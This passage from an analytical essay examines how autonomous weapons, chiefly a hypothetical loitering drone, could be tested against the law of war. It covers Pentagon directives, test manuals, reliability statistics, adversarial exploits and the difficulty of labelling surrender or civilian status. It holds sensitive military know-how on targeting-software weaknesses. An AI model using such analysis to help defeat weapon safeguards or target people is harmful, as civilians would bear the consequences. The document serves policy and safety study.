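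How well the clause works depends on how the officials worded the first approval. If they approved the drone for open desert with almost no civilians, the army has to go back to them before using it near the town, but if they approved it for "land operations", the army can plausibly claim that the approval already covers the town. The Pentagon's working group on autonomous weapons can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only when a part of the department asks.

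### Testing after a change

After a weapon's first operational test, the directive requires appropriate testing of any further change to make sure that critical safety features still work. It has additional rules for changes to what it calls operating states, which for the drone might be searching, tracking, diving and returning. A new state requires its own tests, and a change in how the drone moves between states may require repeating the operational test of the whole system. Retraining the camera software changes none of these states, so it might get only the testing required for any change, even though it could matter most to people on the ground. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation decides much of this, and the Pentagon cut that office heavily in 2025.

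Testers also have to confirm that engineers can reprogram the software quickly using new data. The drones in Kwik's example, which misclassified people in regional clothing, would need this kind of reprogramming. But a quickly corrected version will have had less testing than the one it replaces. The directive requires both quick reprogramming and retesting, and commanders will sometimes not have time for both.

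Before fielding, the senior officials must verify that someone will monitor the weapon for changes in its surroundings, data and use. In a survey by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, officials from three of ten military AI projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) notes that some of the projects were at an early stage. The auditors were checking compliance with a 2021 memo on responsible AI, which the review's director described as "not a department instruction". The directive's monitoring requirement for weapons has more force than that memo.

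### Four datasets and a hidden exam

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing of autonomous and AI-enabled systems. It focuses on supervised learning, in which engineers train a model on examples that people have labelled, such as photographs marked "tank" or "tractor".

The manual divides the data into four sets. Developers use the training dataset to teach the model, and nobody may use it to evaluate operational performance. Developers use the validation dataset, which comes from the same population of examples, to check how well the model is learning and to adjust its settings. Once learning is complete, developers and testers use a test dataset to find out what the model can and can't do, and they share it so that they measure the same thing. The independent test dataset has no items in common with the other three, and testers keep it from the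 developers.

Withholding the independent dataset matters because developers who can see the test images will tend to build a drone that does well on those images, even if they don't mean to cheat. This protection weakens as testers reuse the dataset. If they report that the drone failed on white ambulances at dusk, and the developers add a thousand white ambulances to the training data, the next score on the same images will overstate how well the drone performs. Adding new images to the dataset over time would partly solve this, and the manual suggests doing so but does not require it.

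The independent dataset has to represent real operations and allow for spurious or erroneous inputs. It mixes examples like those in the training data with out-of-distribution samples, which differ from anything the developers used. For a drone trained on desert images, these samples could include streets, snow or a tractor piled with mattresses. The manual does not specify how many such samples to include or how much they must differ from the training data. It tells testers to use existing scenarios, such as the ones the Pentagon uses for defence planning. Planners write those scenarios to work out what forces a war would need, so they may contain few markets or police cars unless the testers add them.

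Testers must also define criteria for whether the operational test is adequate. The manual suggests, for example, measuring how much the test data differ from the training data and how closely they match the environment in which the weapon will operate. The match includes combinations of features, because a dataset might contain many dusk scenes and many trucks with trailers, but no truck with a trailer at dusk. Combinatorial testing, which the manual also recommends, looks for such gaps systematically, but it can only combine features that testers have thought to list. They would probably not have listed the camera angle in Kwik's example.

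### What the standard scores measure

The manual requires test plans to include metrics such as accuracy, precision and recall. Accuracy is the share of all objects that the software classifies correctly. Precision is the share of its "tank" markings that are correct, and recall is the share of real tanks that it marks as tanks. The invented numbers below use the earlier error rate of one civilian vehicle in a thousand and an hour of traffic past the town. Both columns describe the same software, and the town figures are expected values.

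| | Test dataset | One hour near the town |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 100 | 2 |
| Civilian vehicles | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Tanks marked as tanks | 95 | 1.9 |
| Civilian vehicles marked as tanks | 1 | 2 |
| Recall | 95% | 95% |
| Accuracy | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| Precision | 99% | 49% |

Near the town, about half of the vehicles that the drone marks for attack are civilian, even though its accuracy has gone up. An official who saw only the accuracy scores would conclude that the drone was safer in town. Testers could catch the problem by applying the manual's adequacy criteria, because a dataset with one tank for every ten civilian vehicles is a poor match for traffic on the ring road.

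All three metrics also depend on what the labels mean. If the label is "tank", marking a tank whose crew is surrendering counts as correct. A test team could instead label the images "lawful target" and "not a lawful target". Precision would then measure distinction, to the extent that the people who wrote the labels understood it. The manual allows this, because teams can add metrics tailored to the mission, but does not require it. None of the three metrics measures proportionality, because none compares the harm to people in the apartment block with the value of destroying the tank outside.

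The manual is similarly open-ended about safety. Its examples of what could go wrong are accidents, mistakes and misuse that harm "users, equipment, or other systems", with no mention of civilians. Testers must also evaluate the consequences of system errors and measure how often the system performs unintended tasks. They could count endangered civilians under either requirement, but they could also follow every procedure in the manual without doing so.

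The manual covers the period after fielding more fully than Porter and colleagues' scheme, which has little detail on it. The program manager must set criteria in advance for triggering new operational tests. Test organisations must support monitoring of the fielded system and enable early detection of data drift, a gradual form of distribution shift. The monitoring may include automatic alerts, a way to disengage the system, and a return to an earlier version or a safer mode if problems appear. For the drone, the safer mode could require an operator to approve every attack. Returning to an earlier version would help if an update had caused the problem, but not if the cause was an influx of refugees into the town.

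### The AI that the manual leaves out

The manual "does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI". The plan was to extend it to these types once test procedures for them had matured. In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, often in a simulator. Generative AI includes the large language models behind chatbots.

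This is a large gap. An engineer might train the drone's camera software on labelled images but use reinforcement learning for the part that decides where to search and when to dive. The manual would then cover only the first part, even though the moment of attack depends on both. In June 2026 the Pentagon's chief AI officer announced "an interoperable network of AI agents" for commanders, NDTV reported, and such agents presumably rely on generative models. The directive makes no exception for any type of AI, so testers must still show sufficient confidence in a weapon that uses one of the excluded types, but the manual gives them no procedure for doing it.

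### What the lawyers receive

One would most expect distinction and proportionality to be named in the legal review. The directive requires lawyers to assess whether an autonomous weapon is consistent with all applicable law, particularly the law of war. They complete a preliminary review before development and a full one before fielding. Modifications also need legal review.

The preliminary review takes place before the finished weapon has been tested. The later review could use the test results, but the directive does not require the lawyers to examine them or to tell the testers which scenarios they need. The manual calls for AI experts on the team that plans the tests but does not mention lawyers. The lawyers may therefore receive a report that the drone has 99% precision when they need to know how many civilian vehicles it would mark in an hour near a town, and which kinds. Answering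 that question might take a few extra days of flying if the lawyers raise it before the trials, but could require a new trial if they raise it afterwards.

In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo to speed up approval of weapons that shoot down drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish reviewing such a weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need. Officials must accept test results from other services and agencies when commanders face the same threat. If testing indicates a low or manageable risk, they will issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals. The Pentagon released a corrected copy of the memo in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

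Time-limited approval is a form of staged fielding, and it makes sense for soldiers on a base under nightly drone attack. Reusing test results is riskier. Two bases may face the same enemy drone, but if one is in a desert and the other is beside a civilian airfield, a trial at the first provides little evidence about what the weapon would do to other aircraft at the second. The memo also refers to "use case" when it tells officials to accept earlier clearances, so the risk depends largely on whether they treat the two bases as the same use case.

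### The orders of 2026

The White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive, and required annual reviews after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December. The memorandum also called for standard methods of testing and validating national security AI within 120 days, and for a national AI test range if Congress provides the money. Officials were to submit the methods for review before publication, "where appropriate", so outsiders may never see some of them.

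The memorandum requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and to operate in accordance with the law. Like the directive, it does not name distinction or proportionality. But its definition of robustness is surprisingly demanding, because a robust system has to maintain a level of performance in a variety of circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Testers who applied that definition to the drone would have to fly it outside its operating envelope, including over the town, even if the army planned to use it only in the desert. The memorandum also requires agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and some commanders will regard those extra flights as one.

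Outside experts disagree about what the updated directive should cover. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers a more modest update. The wider definition would matter a good deal for testing because the current directive applies only to weapon systems. Separate software that picks targets for many different weapons can therefore fall outside its testing rules, even though one fault in that software could misdirect all of them.

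In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, which sets out how US forces choose what to attack. The revised text is not public, but Bloomberg's reporters read it. According to their story, as carried by NDTV, the doctrine warns that relying exclusively on AI "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and requires unambiguous ethical guidelines, which the doctrine does not supply. It also suggests that the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems", and adds material on reducing civilian harm. Doctrine affects operational testing because the typical users in a test are supposed to operate the weapon as their doctrine prescribes. If doctrine comes to have operators watch while software starts attacks, a trial in which they approve each attack will no longer be realistic.

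Responsibility for the tests may also move. Under Project Agincourt, the plan for a new autonomous warfare command, one task force would both run operational tests and handle deployment, according to the National Law Review. Officers under pressure to deploy a drone would then judge whether it was ready. Congress may change the arrangement, since the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a Senate committee has approved its own provisions.

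### Predictability at the United Nations

No treaty specifies how states must test a targeting judgement. Britain and Australia, unlike the United States, are parties to Additional Protocol I and must review new weapons under Article 36. That article does not prescribe a test method or require states to publish the results of the review.

In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Predictability is a different requirement from good judgement by the software. A drone that dives on every tank-shaped object is highly predictable, and a commander who knows this can keep it away from places where its attacks would be unlawful. A drone with much better software, which spares most surrendering crews but attacks a few for no discernible reason, may be harder to use lawfully.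 Predictability is also easier to test, because testers only need to compare what the drone did with what its operators expected, without a legal ruling on every scene.

Glavcom's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, a Ukrainian article relaying a Washington Post report, describes how the American and Russian delegations got several provisions removed from an early draft of the UN text on the last day of talks in September 2026. These included requirements that AI systems act "predictably" and "reliably", and that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike. The Post relied on three people familiar with the closed sessions. If their account is right, the United States opposed an international standard that resembles its own, since the Pentagon's directive already requires weapons to function as anticipated. However, the Pentagon can rewrite that directive, which it could not do with a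 treaty.

When the parties met again in November, nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly, but the talks require consensus, and the United States, Israel and Russia were among the opponents. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that the two-year extension lets countries propose either binding or optional rules. The Red Cross wanted a binding text within a year, along with a ban on using autonomous weapons against people. Such a ban would remove some of the hardest test scenarios, such as telling a fighter from a farmer with a rifle, but testers would still face others, such as a tank beside an apartment block.

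## How many tests would be enough

The Pentagon's directive requires "sufficient confidence" in a weapon but gives no figure. Once someone has decided what rate of wrongful engagements is tolerable, statisticians can calculate how many trials are needed. The calculation is simple, and an ordinary test programme could run enough trials to meet a modest goal. But it assumes that the trials are independent of one another and representative of real missions, and both assumptions are doubtful for a targeting judgement.

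### A clean record

Suppose the loitering drone has the same unknown probability, p, of committing a wrongful engagement in every trial. The chance that it completes n trials without one is (1 − p)^n. If p were high, a long clean run would be very unlikely, so a clean run counts against high values of p. By convention, testers reject any value that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The highest value left is the 95% upper bound:

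p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a weapon makes no errors in n trials, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is close to 3/n once n exceeds about 30. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, testers can put the rate below 1 in 100 with 95% confidence. They need about 3,000 to put it below 1 in 1,000, and about 30,000 for 1 in 10,000. The bound is an upper limit, not a best estimate, so a drone with 3,000 clean trials might make no errors at all or might err nearly once in every 1,000 trials.

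A single failure raises the total by more than half. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report on self-driving cars from the think tank RAND, give a general formula for records that include failures. Applied to the drone, it gives these totals:

| Wrongful engagements in the trials | Trials needed to show fewer than 1 in 1,000 | Trials needed to show fewer than 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
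| 0 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4,740 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 63,000 |

Testers have to choose their plan in advance. Suppose they plan to stop at 3,000 trials but see one failure and extend the test to 4,740 so that the drone can still pass. A drone whose true failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

The test would also reject many drones that meet the requirement. A drone twice as good as required, with a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. Even a drone ten times better than required would fail the test about a quarter of the time. A manufacturer therefore has to build a drone far better than required, or pay for a much longer test that allows a few failures.

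These numbers mean little until someone decides what counts as a trial. If a trial is one civilian vehicle passing under the camera, 3,000 trials take 90 minutes on the town's ring road. But an error rate just under 1 in 1,000 vehicles would still allow nearly two wrongful attacks an hour there. An army that wanted fewer than one wrongful attack in 100 hours would need a rate below 1 in 200,000 vehicles. To show that, it would need 600,000 sightings without an error, which would take 300 hours of flying over the same road. If a trial is a whole mission with a live opponent, 3,000 of them could take years.

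### A million scenarios

Testers could instead try every situation the drone might meet. Suppose they list ten factors, such as the type of vehicle, its distance, the light, the weather and the amount of traffic, and give each factor four levels. That makes 4^10 = 1,048,576 scenarios. Testing each scenario once, at ten minutes each and around the clock, would take about 20 years.

Testing a real weapon involves far more than ten factors. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, add the contents of the machine's memory, the context of the mission and the courses of action open to the machine. They conclude that testers could never try even a representative sample of the combinations. Simple automation does not have this problem. Anti-lock brakes, for instance, respond when the reading from one easily understood sensor crosses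 a threshold.

Combinatorial testing assumes that most faults need only two or three conditions to coincide. For example, the drone might mistake a truck with a trailer for a tank only at dusk, whatever the weather and traffic. Each scenario sets all ten factors, so it tests 45 pairs of levels. A list of 28 well-chosen scenarios, called a covering array, can include all 720 possible pairs. Including all 7,680 combinations of three levels takes at most 112 scenarios.

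That large saving makes covering arrays a good way to look for faults early, but they can miss a fault that occurs only when four conditions combine. Any four factors have 256 combinations of levels, and 112 scenarios can include at most 112 of them. The array can also miss an intermittent fault, because it may try each combination only once. If the drone attacks the truck with a trailer at dusk one time in 50, a single test of that combination will probably not reveal the fault.

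Testers also cannot estimate a failure rate from the array, even if the drone passes every scenario in it. The array gives a snowstorm at midnight as much weight as a clear afternoon, so its 112 scenarios are not a random sample of the conditions the drone will encounter. Testers need the array to find faults and a separate random sample to estimate how often the remaining faults will cause failures.

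### Rare targets

How low the error rate must be depends on how rare lawful targets are. Suppose 1 object in 50 is a lawful target, and the software has a recall (sensitivity) of 95% and a specificity of 98%, so it marks 95% of lawful targets and wrongly marks 2% of other objects. Among 1,000 objects, it would mark an average of 19 of the 20 lawful targets and 19.6 of the other 980 objects. Only about 49% of the objects it marks would be lawful targets.

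Better sensitivity would barely help. Even if the software found every target, only 20 of 39.6 alarms would be right, still about half. The improvement has to come from fewer false alarms on the 980 other objects. For 99% of alarms to be right, the software could wrongly mark only about 1 in 5,100 such objects as targets. By the rule of three, showing that would take about 15,300 sightings of such objects without a false alarm.

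Targets are much rarer near the town, where the drone passes two tanks and 2,000 civilian vehicles in an hour. Meeting the same standard there would require a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 104,000, and demonstrating that rate would take more than 310,000 sightings without a false alarm. A test requirement can therefore be far too lenient if it specifies the error rate per object but not the expected mix of objects.

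### What aircraft and cars have shown

Aviation engineers faced a much harder version of this problem, because the usual requirement for airliners was less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion flight hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Engineers who ran 10,000 copies continuously would wait 114 years, on average, to see one failure.

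Butler and Finelli also asked whether engineers could do better by fixing faults and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the goal, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Those figures don't rule out testing a drone, because nobody is asking for one wrongful engagement in a billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) notes that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because they need sophisticated technology for protection from the enemy, and simple designs are better for protection from faults. But small risks add up across a fleet. If 100 drones each spend an hour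 a day near a town like this one, they will pass 200,000 civilian vehicles, and an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 20 wrongful attacks a day.

Littlewood and Strigini also give a formula for the chance that software runs for another t hours without failure after t₀ clean hours. For an observer with no prior opinion about the software, that chance is t₀/(t + t₀). A drone with 1,000 clean hours has a 91% chance of completing another 100, but only a 50% chance of completing another 1,000. Real observers usually know something about the software, but Littlewood and Strigini reply that such quibbles can't close a gap of several orders of magnitude. That is true for airliners but less obviously so for a weapon with a modest reliability target.

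Further testing also yields less over time. Littlewood and Strigini present data from a command and control system in which the average time to the next failure was 289 units after the 40th failure and 1,054 after the 130th. This average grew less than fourfold while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Engineers tend to find the frequent faults first, so each later fix removes a smaller part of the risk.

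Self-driving cars are the nearest civilian comparison. Human drivers in the United States were killing about 1.09 people per 100 million miles when Kalra and Paddock wrote. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars did no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of continuous driving. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not demonstrate safety through test driving before releasing the cars, at least for deaths and injuries.

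Ten years later, Waymo has nearly reached the first figure. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, with 95% fewer serious-injury or fatal crashes than its benchmark for human drivers. The company got those miles by carrying passengers. It describes the comparison as retrospective and bases its decisions about readiness on a separate safety case.

Waymo's crash figures show how much the upper bound given by the rule of three depends on the number of miles driven. They show no serious-injury or fatal crashes in Los Angeles or Atlanta. Waymo's cars had driven 67.1 million miles in Los Angeles, so the upper bound there is about 0.045 crashes per million miles, well below the human benchmark of 0.15. They had driven only 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, so the bound there is 0.35, above the human benchmark of 0.22. On these figures alone, we can't yet rule out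 that the cars have more of these crashes than human drivers in Atlanta.

This is encouraging for staged fielding, since Waymo accumulated its evidence in service and crashes that injure people are common enough to measure. The equivalent for a drone would be the objects it wrongly marks in shadow mode, which are far more common than wrongful attacks. But there is no military equivalent of the police crash records from which Waymo derives its human benchmark. According to Quartz (2026), analysts also point out that the cars keep to urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. An army can't map a battlefield in the same way, and it faces an enemy trying to make its weapons fail, whereas other drivers aren't trying to make Waymo's cars crash.

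### Getting more from each trial

If ordinary trials rarely include dangerous situations, testers can include them more often and correct for this afterwards, a method called importance sampling. Suppose ambulances driving close behind tanks make up 1 in 1,000 of the drone's real encounters but half of its trials. Testers would then count each failure in those trials as 1/500 of a failure when estimating the overall rate.

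Testing rare encounters separately can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. If the drone passes 300 ambulance trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate in those encounters is about 1 in 100. Ambulances make up 1 in 1,000 of all encounters, so at that bound they add at most 1 in 100,000 to the overall failure rate. Random sampling would need about 300,000 trials to support the same bound.

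This approach works only if testers know how common the dangerous encounters are and have some reason to believe that the other 99.9% are safe. If dangerous encounters make up 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 1,000, their contribution to the failure rate could be ten times larger. Without a good argument that the remaining encounters are safe, testers would again need 300,000 ordinary trials. Sparrow and colleagues think the relevant frequencies are probably unknown for autonomous systems, even without an enemy. They put more hope in searching efficiently for the situations in which a system fails, which helps engineers repair it but does not produce a failure rate.

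Another approach also uses evidence gathered before the trials. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor starts with a probability for every possible failure rate and updates those probabilities as results come in. Few people could defend a complete set of starting probabilities for a new weapon. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) explains and extends conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor commits to only one or two prior beliefs. The method then calculates the lowest confidence in the software that is consistent with those beliefs and the test results.

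Suppose the army will accept a rate of 1 in 10,000, and before any trials an assessor is 75% confident that the rate is no more than 1 in 100,000. Under the most pessimistic reading, the other 25% lies just above the acceptable limit, and the assessor reaches 95% confidence after about 20,500 clean trials, compared with 30,000 under the ordinary method. An assessor who starts at 90% needs about 8,300, and one who starts at 50% needs about 32,700, slightly more than the ordinary method. The ordinary 95% means that an unacceptable drone would have at most a 5% chance of passing the test, while the Bayesian 95% is the assessor's own probability that this drone is acceptable.

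Similarly, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) finds that fairly high prior confidence in a self-driving car could reduce the test driving to a feasible amount. The main difficulty is justifying 90% confidence in a new kind of weapon, and the developer's record is one possible source. Under a simple formula that Littlewood and Strigini use, a developer whose last n products all met their goals has a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding with the next, so eight successes would justify 90%. But the ninth product has to resemble the other eight, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure whether it does. For example, eight successful missiles would be weak evidence that the same company's software can recognise a surrender.

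Formal methods avoid sampling. Engineers write a precise specification and prove mathematically that the software meets it for every permitted input. According to a NASA page that Butler maintained, there was no alternative to formal methods for life-critical systems, because nobody could measure reliability as high as those systems require. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends formal methods as a complement to physical tests.

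For the drone, engineers could prove that the software never commands a dive when the navigation system places the drone outside its area, or after the hour has ended. No number of flights could establish this as firmly. The proof wouldn't help if enemy jamming made the navigation system report the wrong position. As Littlewood and Strigini point out, a proof applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and the real surroundings may differ. It is also hard to see how engineers would formally define "this crew is surrendering". They could prove that small changes in an image never change the software's answer, but the software might still be consistently wrong.

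### What staging adds

Graded autonomy makes more trials available. Ten drones in shadow mode, each flying five hours a day near the town, would together pass 100,000 civilian vehicles daily. In three days they could nominally support a claim of fewer than 1 wrongful marking in 100,000. To count wrongful markings, analysts would only have to investigate the objects that the software marked. Finding the tanks it missed would take more work, because those are among the objects it didn't mark.

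The later stages supply far fewer trials. In this invented programme, the drone has a clean record throughout:

| Source of evidence | Trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode in the desert | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Shadow mode near the town | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Attacks near the town, each with an operator's approval | 60 | 1 in 20 |
| All of it together | 33,060 | 1 in 11,000 |

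The last row looks the most impressive but is the least useful, because it applies only to future missions with the same mix of locations, about nine-tenths of them in the desert. An army deciding whether to drop the approval requirement near the town has 3,000 relevant trials of what the software would have marked and 60 of complete attacks. Another million desert trials would greatly improve the combined figure without changing either of those numbers. They might justify more prior confidence in the software's basic ability to recognise a tank, but that would need a separate argument.

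Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, after 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of reaching 10,000 in total without one is 1,000/10,000, or 10%. The chance is about the same whether an army gets there in one jump or in 22 small steps, each with about a 90% chance of staying failure-free. Small steps don't make a failure less likely unless the army learns something from them and changes the drone. They do mean fewer drones are flying when a failure comes, and in shadow mode nobody dies from it.

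Gates can also let a bad drone through if manufacturers are free to keep trying. A version whose true rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing a 95% test. If a manufacturer submits ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. An official who sees only the successful test would have no reason to suspect this. Tate and Sparrow's proposal to count the entire test history would help, because the record would include any failed tests.

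### Trials that resemble each other

All these totals assume independent trials, but shadow mode produces trials in clusters. The 2,000 vehicles seen in one hour share the same light, haze and camera, and many of them will return the next day because their drivers live nearby. Survey statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the size of each cluster and r measures how alike its members are, from 0 to 1. Ten one-hour flights give 20,000 sightings. If r is only 0.01, they are equivalent to about 950 independent sightings, and the upper bound on the error rate when no errors are observed rises from about 1 in 6,700 to about 1 in 320.

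In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) address the same problem for failures that come in bursts. Their model uses one probability that a trial fails and another that a failure follows a failure. In the extreme case, every trial repeats the result of the one before, so 3,000 trials without a failure provide no more evidence than one. Salako and Zhao find that assuming independence can make reliability claims extremely optimistic.

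Their other paper shows that a clean record can eventually lower an assessor's confidence. For example, the assessor who began 75% confident in a rate of 1 in 100,000 might also have a 5% suspicion, a figure invented here, that the results are strongly linked. By the paper's method, the assessor's guaranteed confidence that the drone meets the 1 in 10,000 limit would peak at about 90% after 35,000 clean trials and fall to about 85% after 100,000, never reaching 95%. Even a very good drone should have failed by then, so a problem with the test becomes more plausible. Salako and Zhao suggest that the test cases may be too easy or the test oracle may be missing failures.

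I think a sensible tester would react this way, though an official who wants a simple pass mark might find it odd.

Sparrow and colleagues warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly at the same moment. A hundred drones of the same model might all misidentify the same kind of tractor on the first morning of the harvest, whereas a hundred soldiers who each make a rare mistake will usually make different ones on different days. An acceptable average error rate can therefore conceal the risk of many errors at once.

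### Conditions that change

An enemy can make a rare failure common. Suppose a certain pattern of netting makes the drone mark ambulances as tanks, and the pattern occurs naturally in 1 of every 100,000 scenes. Random trials would rarely include it, so the drone could have an excellent test record. But an enemy who discovered the pattern and wanted a propaganda victory could put it on every road.

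More trials of the old kind don't help with this. Porter and colleagues suggest instead comparing how quickly opponents find a new trick with how quickly engineers can counter it. If the enemy needs two weeks to find each trick and the army needs six to correct and retest the software, the drone is vulnerable for six weeks out of every eight. A test team playing the enemy could estimate both times, although a real enemy may well be faster.

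Distribution shift causes a similar problem without anyone intending it. If refugees on overloaded tractors come to make up 10% of the traffic, and no earlier trial included anything like them, testers can't use the old results to limit how often the drone will mark them. In the worst case it marks them all, and the overall error rate is at least 1 in 10, despite 3,000 error-free trials on other traffic. Testers can get a new bound by sampling the new traffic, but only after someone notices the change.

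When the software changes, it is unclear how much of the earlier test record still counts. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes, and that a long run without failures seems to be the only way to become confident in the repair. They are cautious about stepwise improvement for the same reason. It works when each change is small and engineers understand how the parts interact, but in some large programs fixes eventually become as likely to do harm as good. The Department of Defense's guidebook lists rapid configuration changes among the obstacles to generalising test results.

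An assessor can still use the old version's record after a software change. If that record and an analysis of the change justify 90% confidence that the new version meets the stricter goal of 1 in 100,000, the earlier calculation applies, and about 8,300 trials without a failure would be enough to accept it at 1 in 10,000. Shadow flights near the town could supply that many vehicles in an afternoon, although clustered vehicles would count as far fewer independent trials. Supervised attacks are much slower. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 100 takes about 300 of them without a failure, which would take 30 weeks for a force that makes ten a week. If engineers update the software every month, no version will be in use long enough to complete that stage.

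## Whether a targeting judgement has a right answer to test against

All of these calculations assume that testers can recognise a wrongful engagement. To score a trial, they need a test oracle, which is a way of determining the correct answer. For some targeting judgements the correct answer is a fact that testers can look up or arrange themselves, but for others it is a legal opinion, and competent people may disagree about the same scene.

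### From tanks to surrenders

Distinction is easiest to score when the target is an object of a known type, such as a tank that testers have parked on the range. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), the philosopher Robert Sparrow (not the test analyst cited earlier) accepted that systems of the time could already tell a tank from civilian cars and trucks. Ships may be easier still, because each has its own acoustic profile.

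Sparrow's hard case is surrender. The software has to notice that the crew have dropped their weapons, left cover and raised their hands, which is easier now because computer vision has improved a great deal since 2015. But the signals vary between countries and between types of unit, so Sparrow argues that recognising a surrender means recognising intentions. People who surrender intend to stop fighting and put themselves in the enemy's power. They also intend the enemy to see this, and to make it so plain that missing it would be unreasonable. People who appear to surrender may instead be pretending, which is a war crime if they use the pretence to kill, and a weapon that can't detect pretence is easy to fool.

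Article 41 of Additional Protocol I protects a person who "in the circumstances, should be recognized" as out of the fight. In a staged trial, testers can tell the actors playing the crew whether to surrender sincerely, but those instructions don't settle whether a drone 300 metres up should have recognised a shirt waved from a hatch. Someone has to rule on that, and on whether the standard depends on the drone's camera, in which case an army could lower it by buying a worse camera.

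The drone can't take prisoners either. If it spares the crew and no troops arrive, Sparrow thinks the crew may take up arms again after a reasonable time. The same three people beside the same tank could be protected at 14:10 and lawful targets that evening, so nobody can label the evening's image correctly without knowing what happened earlier.

It can be similarly hard to tell whether someone is wounded. *Targeting people* (2019), a policy note from the British non-profit Article 36, lists people who are defenceless because they are unconscious, wounded or sick among those whom attackers must spare. A soldier lying still beside the tank might be wounded or taking cover. Testers know which it is in a staged trial, but analysts may never find out after a shadow-mode flight.

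Lawyers also disagree about when civilians who take a direct part in hostilities lose and regain their protection, such as whether a farmer who lays mines at night may be attacked while he ploughs by day. The Pentagon told the journalist Charlie Savage, in *Q&A with the Pentagon about Battle Damage Assessments*, that people who provide support services to an armed group count as non-combatants if they don't belong to it or take a direct part in hostilities. The right label for a man unloading a truck therefore depends on what is in the crates, where they are going and whether he belongs to the group.

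Disagreement over labels limits what a test can show. Suppose two lawyers label 3,000 scenes and disagree about 60 of them. If the software always matches the first lawyer's labels, it has made no errors by that standard, and testers can put its error rate below 1 in 1,000. By the second lawyer's labels it has made 60 errors, a rate of 1 in 50. More trials won't remove this discrepancy, because each new batch will contain disputed scenes too. The testers could leave those scenes out, but the test wouldn't measure how the drone handles them.

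Even with agreed labels, someone has to choose a pass mark. Sparrow describes three candidates: how well soldiers actually recognise surrender, how well they would if they made every reasonable effort, and near perfection. Suppose soldiers in the field recognise 90 of 100 surrenders and would recognise 97 if they made every reasonable effort. A drone that recognises 95 meets only the lowest standard. Sparrow argues that people who care mainly about reducing deaths should accept it, while people who think a surrendered soldier has a right not to be attacked should expect at least 97.

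*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) responds to the objection that autonomous weapons can't recognise such cues, and regards modern autonomous weapons as a step towards less brutal warfare. It may be right about the machines, but testers would still need the rulings to demonstrate it. An army could avoid much of the problem by restricting the targets. If a weapon attacks only units that are firing, testers can easily check its judgements because they know who fired. Sparrow expects enemy troops to learn to stop firing whenever such a weapon is near, which would be lawful and would make the weapon much less useful.

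### Estimating the harm

Proportionality is harder to score than distinction. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a benchmark of language models that make simulated military decisions, counts any strike on a purely civilian target as an apparent breach of distinction. For strikes on targets that serve both civilians and the military, it records only that a careful proportionality assessment is needed, without specifying what the assessment should conclude.

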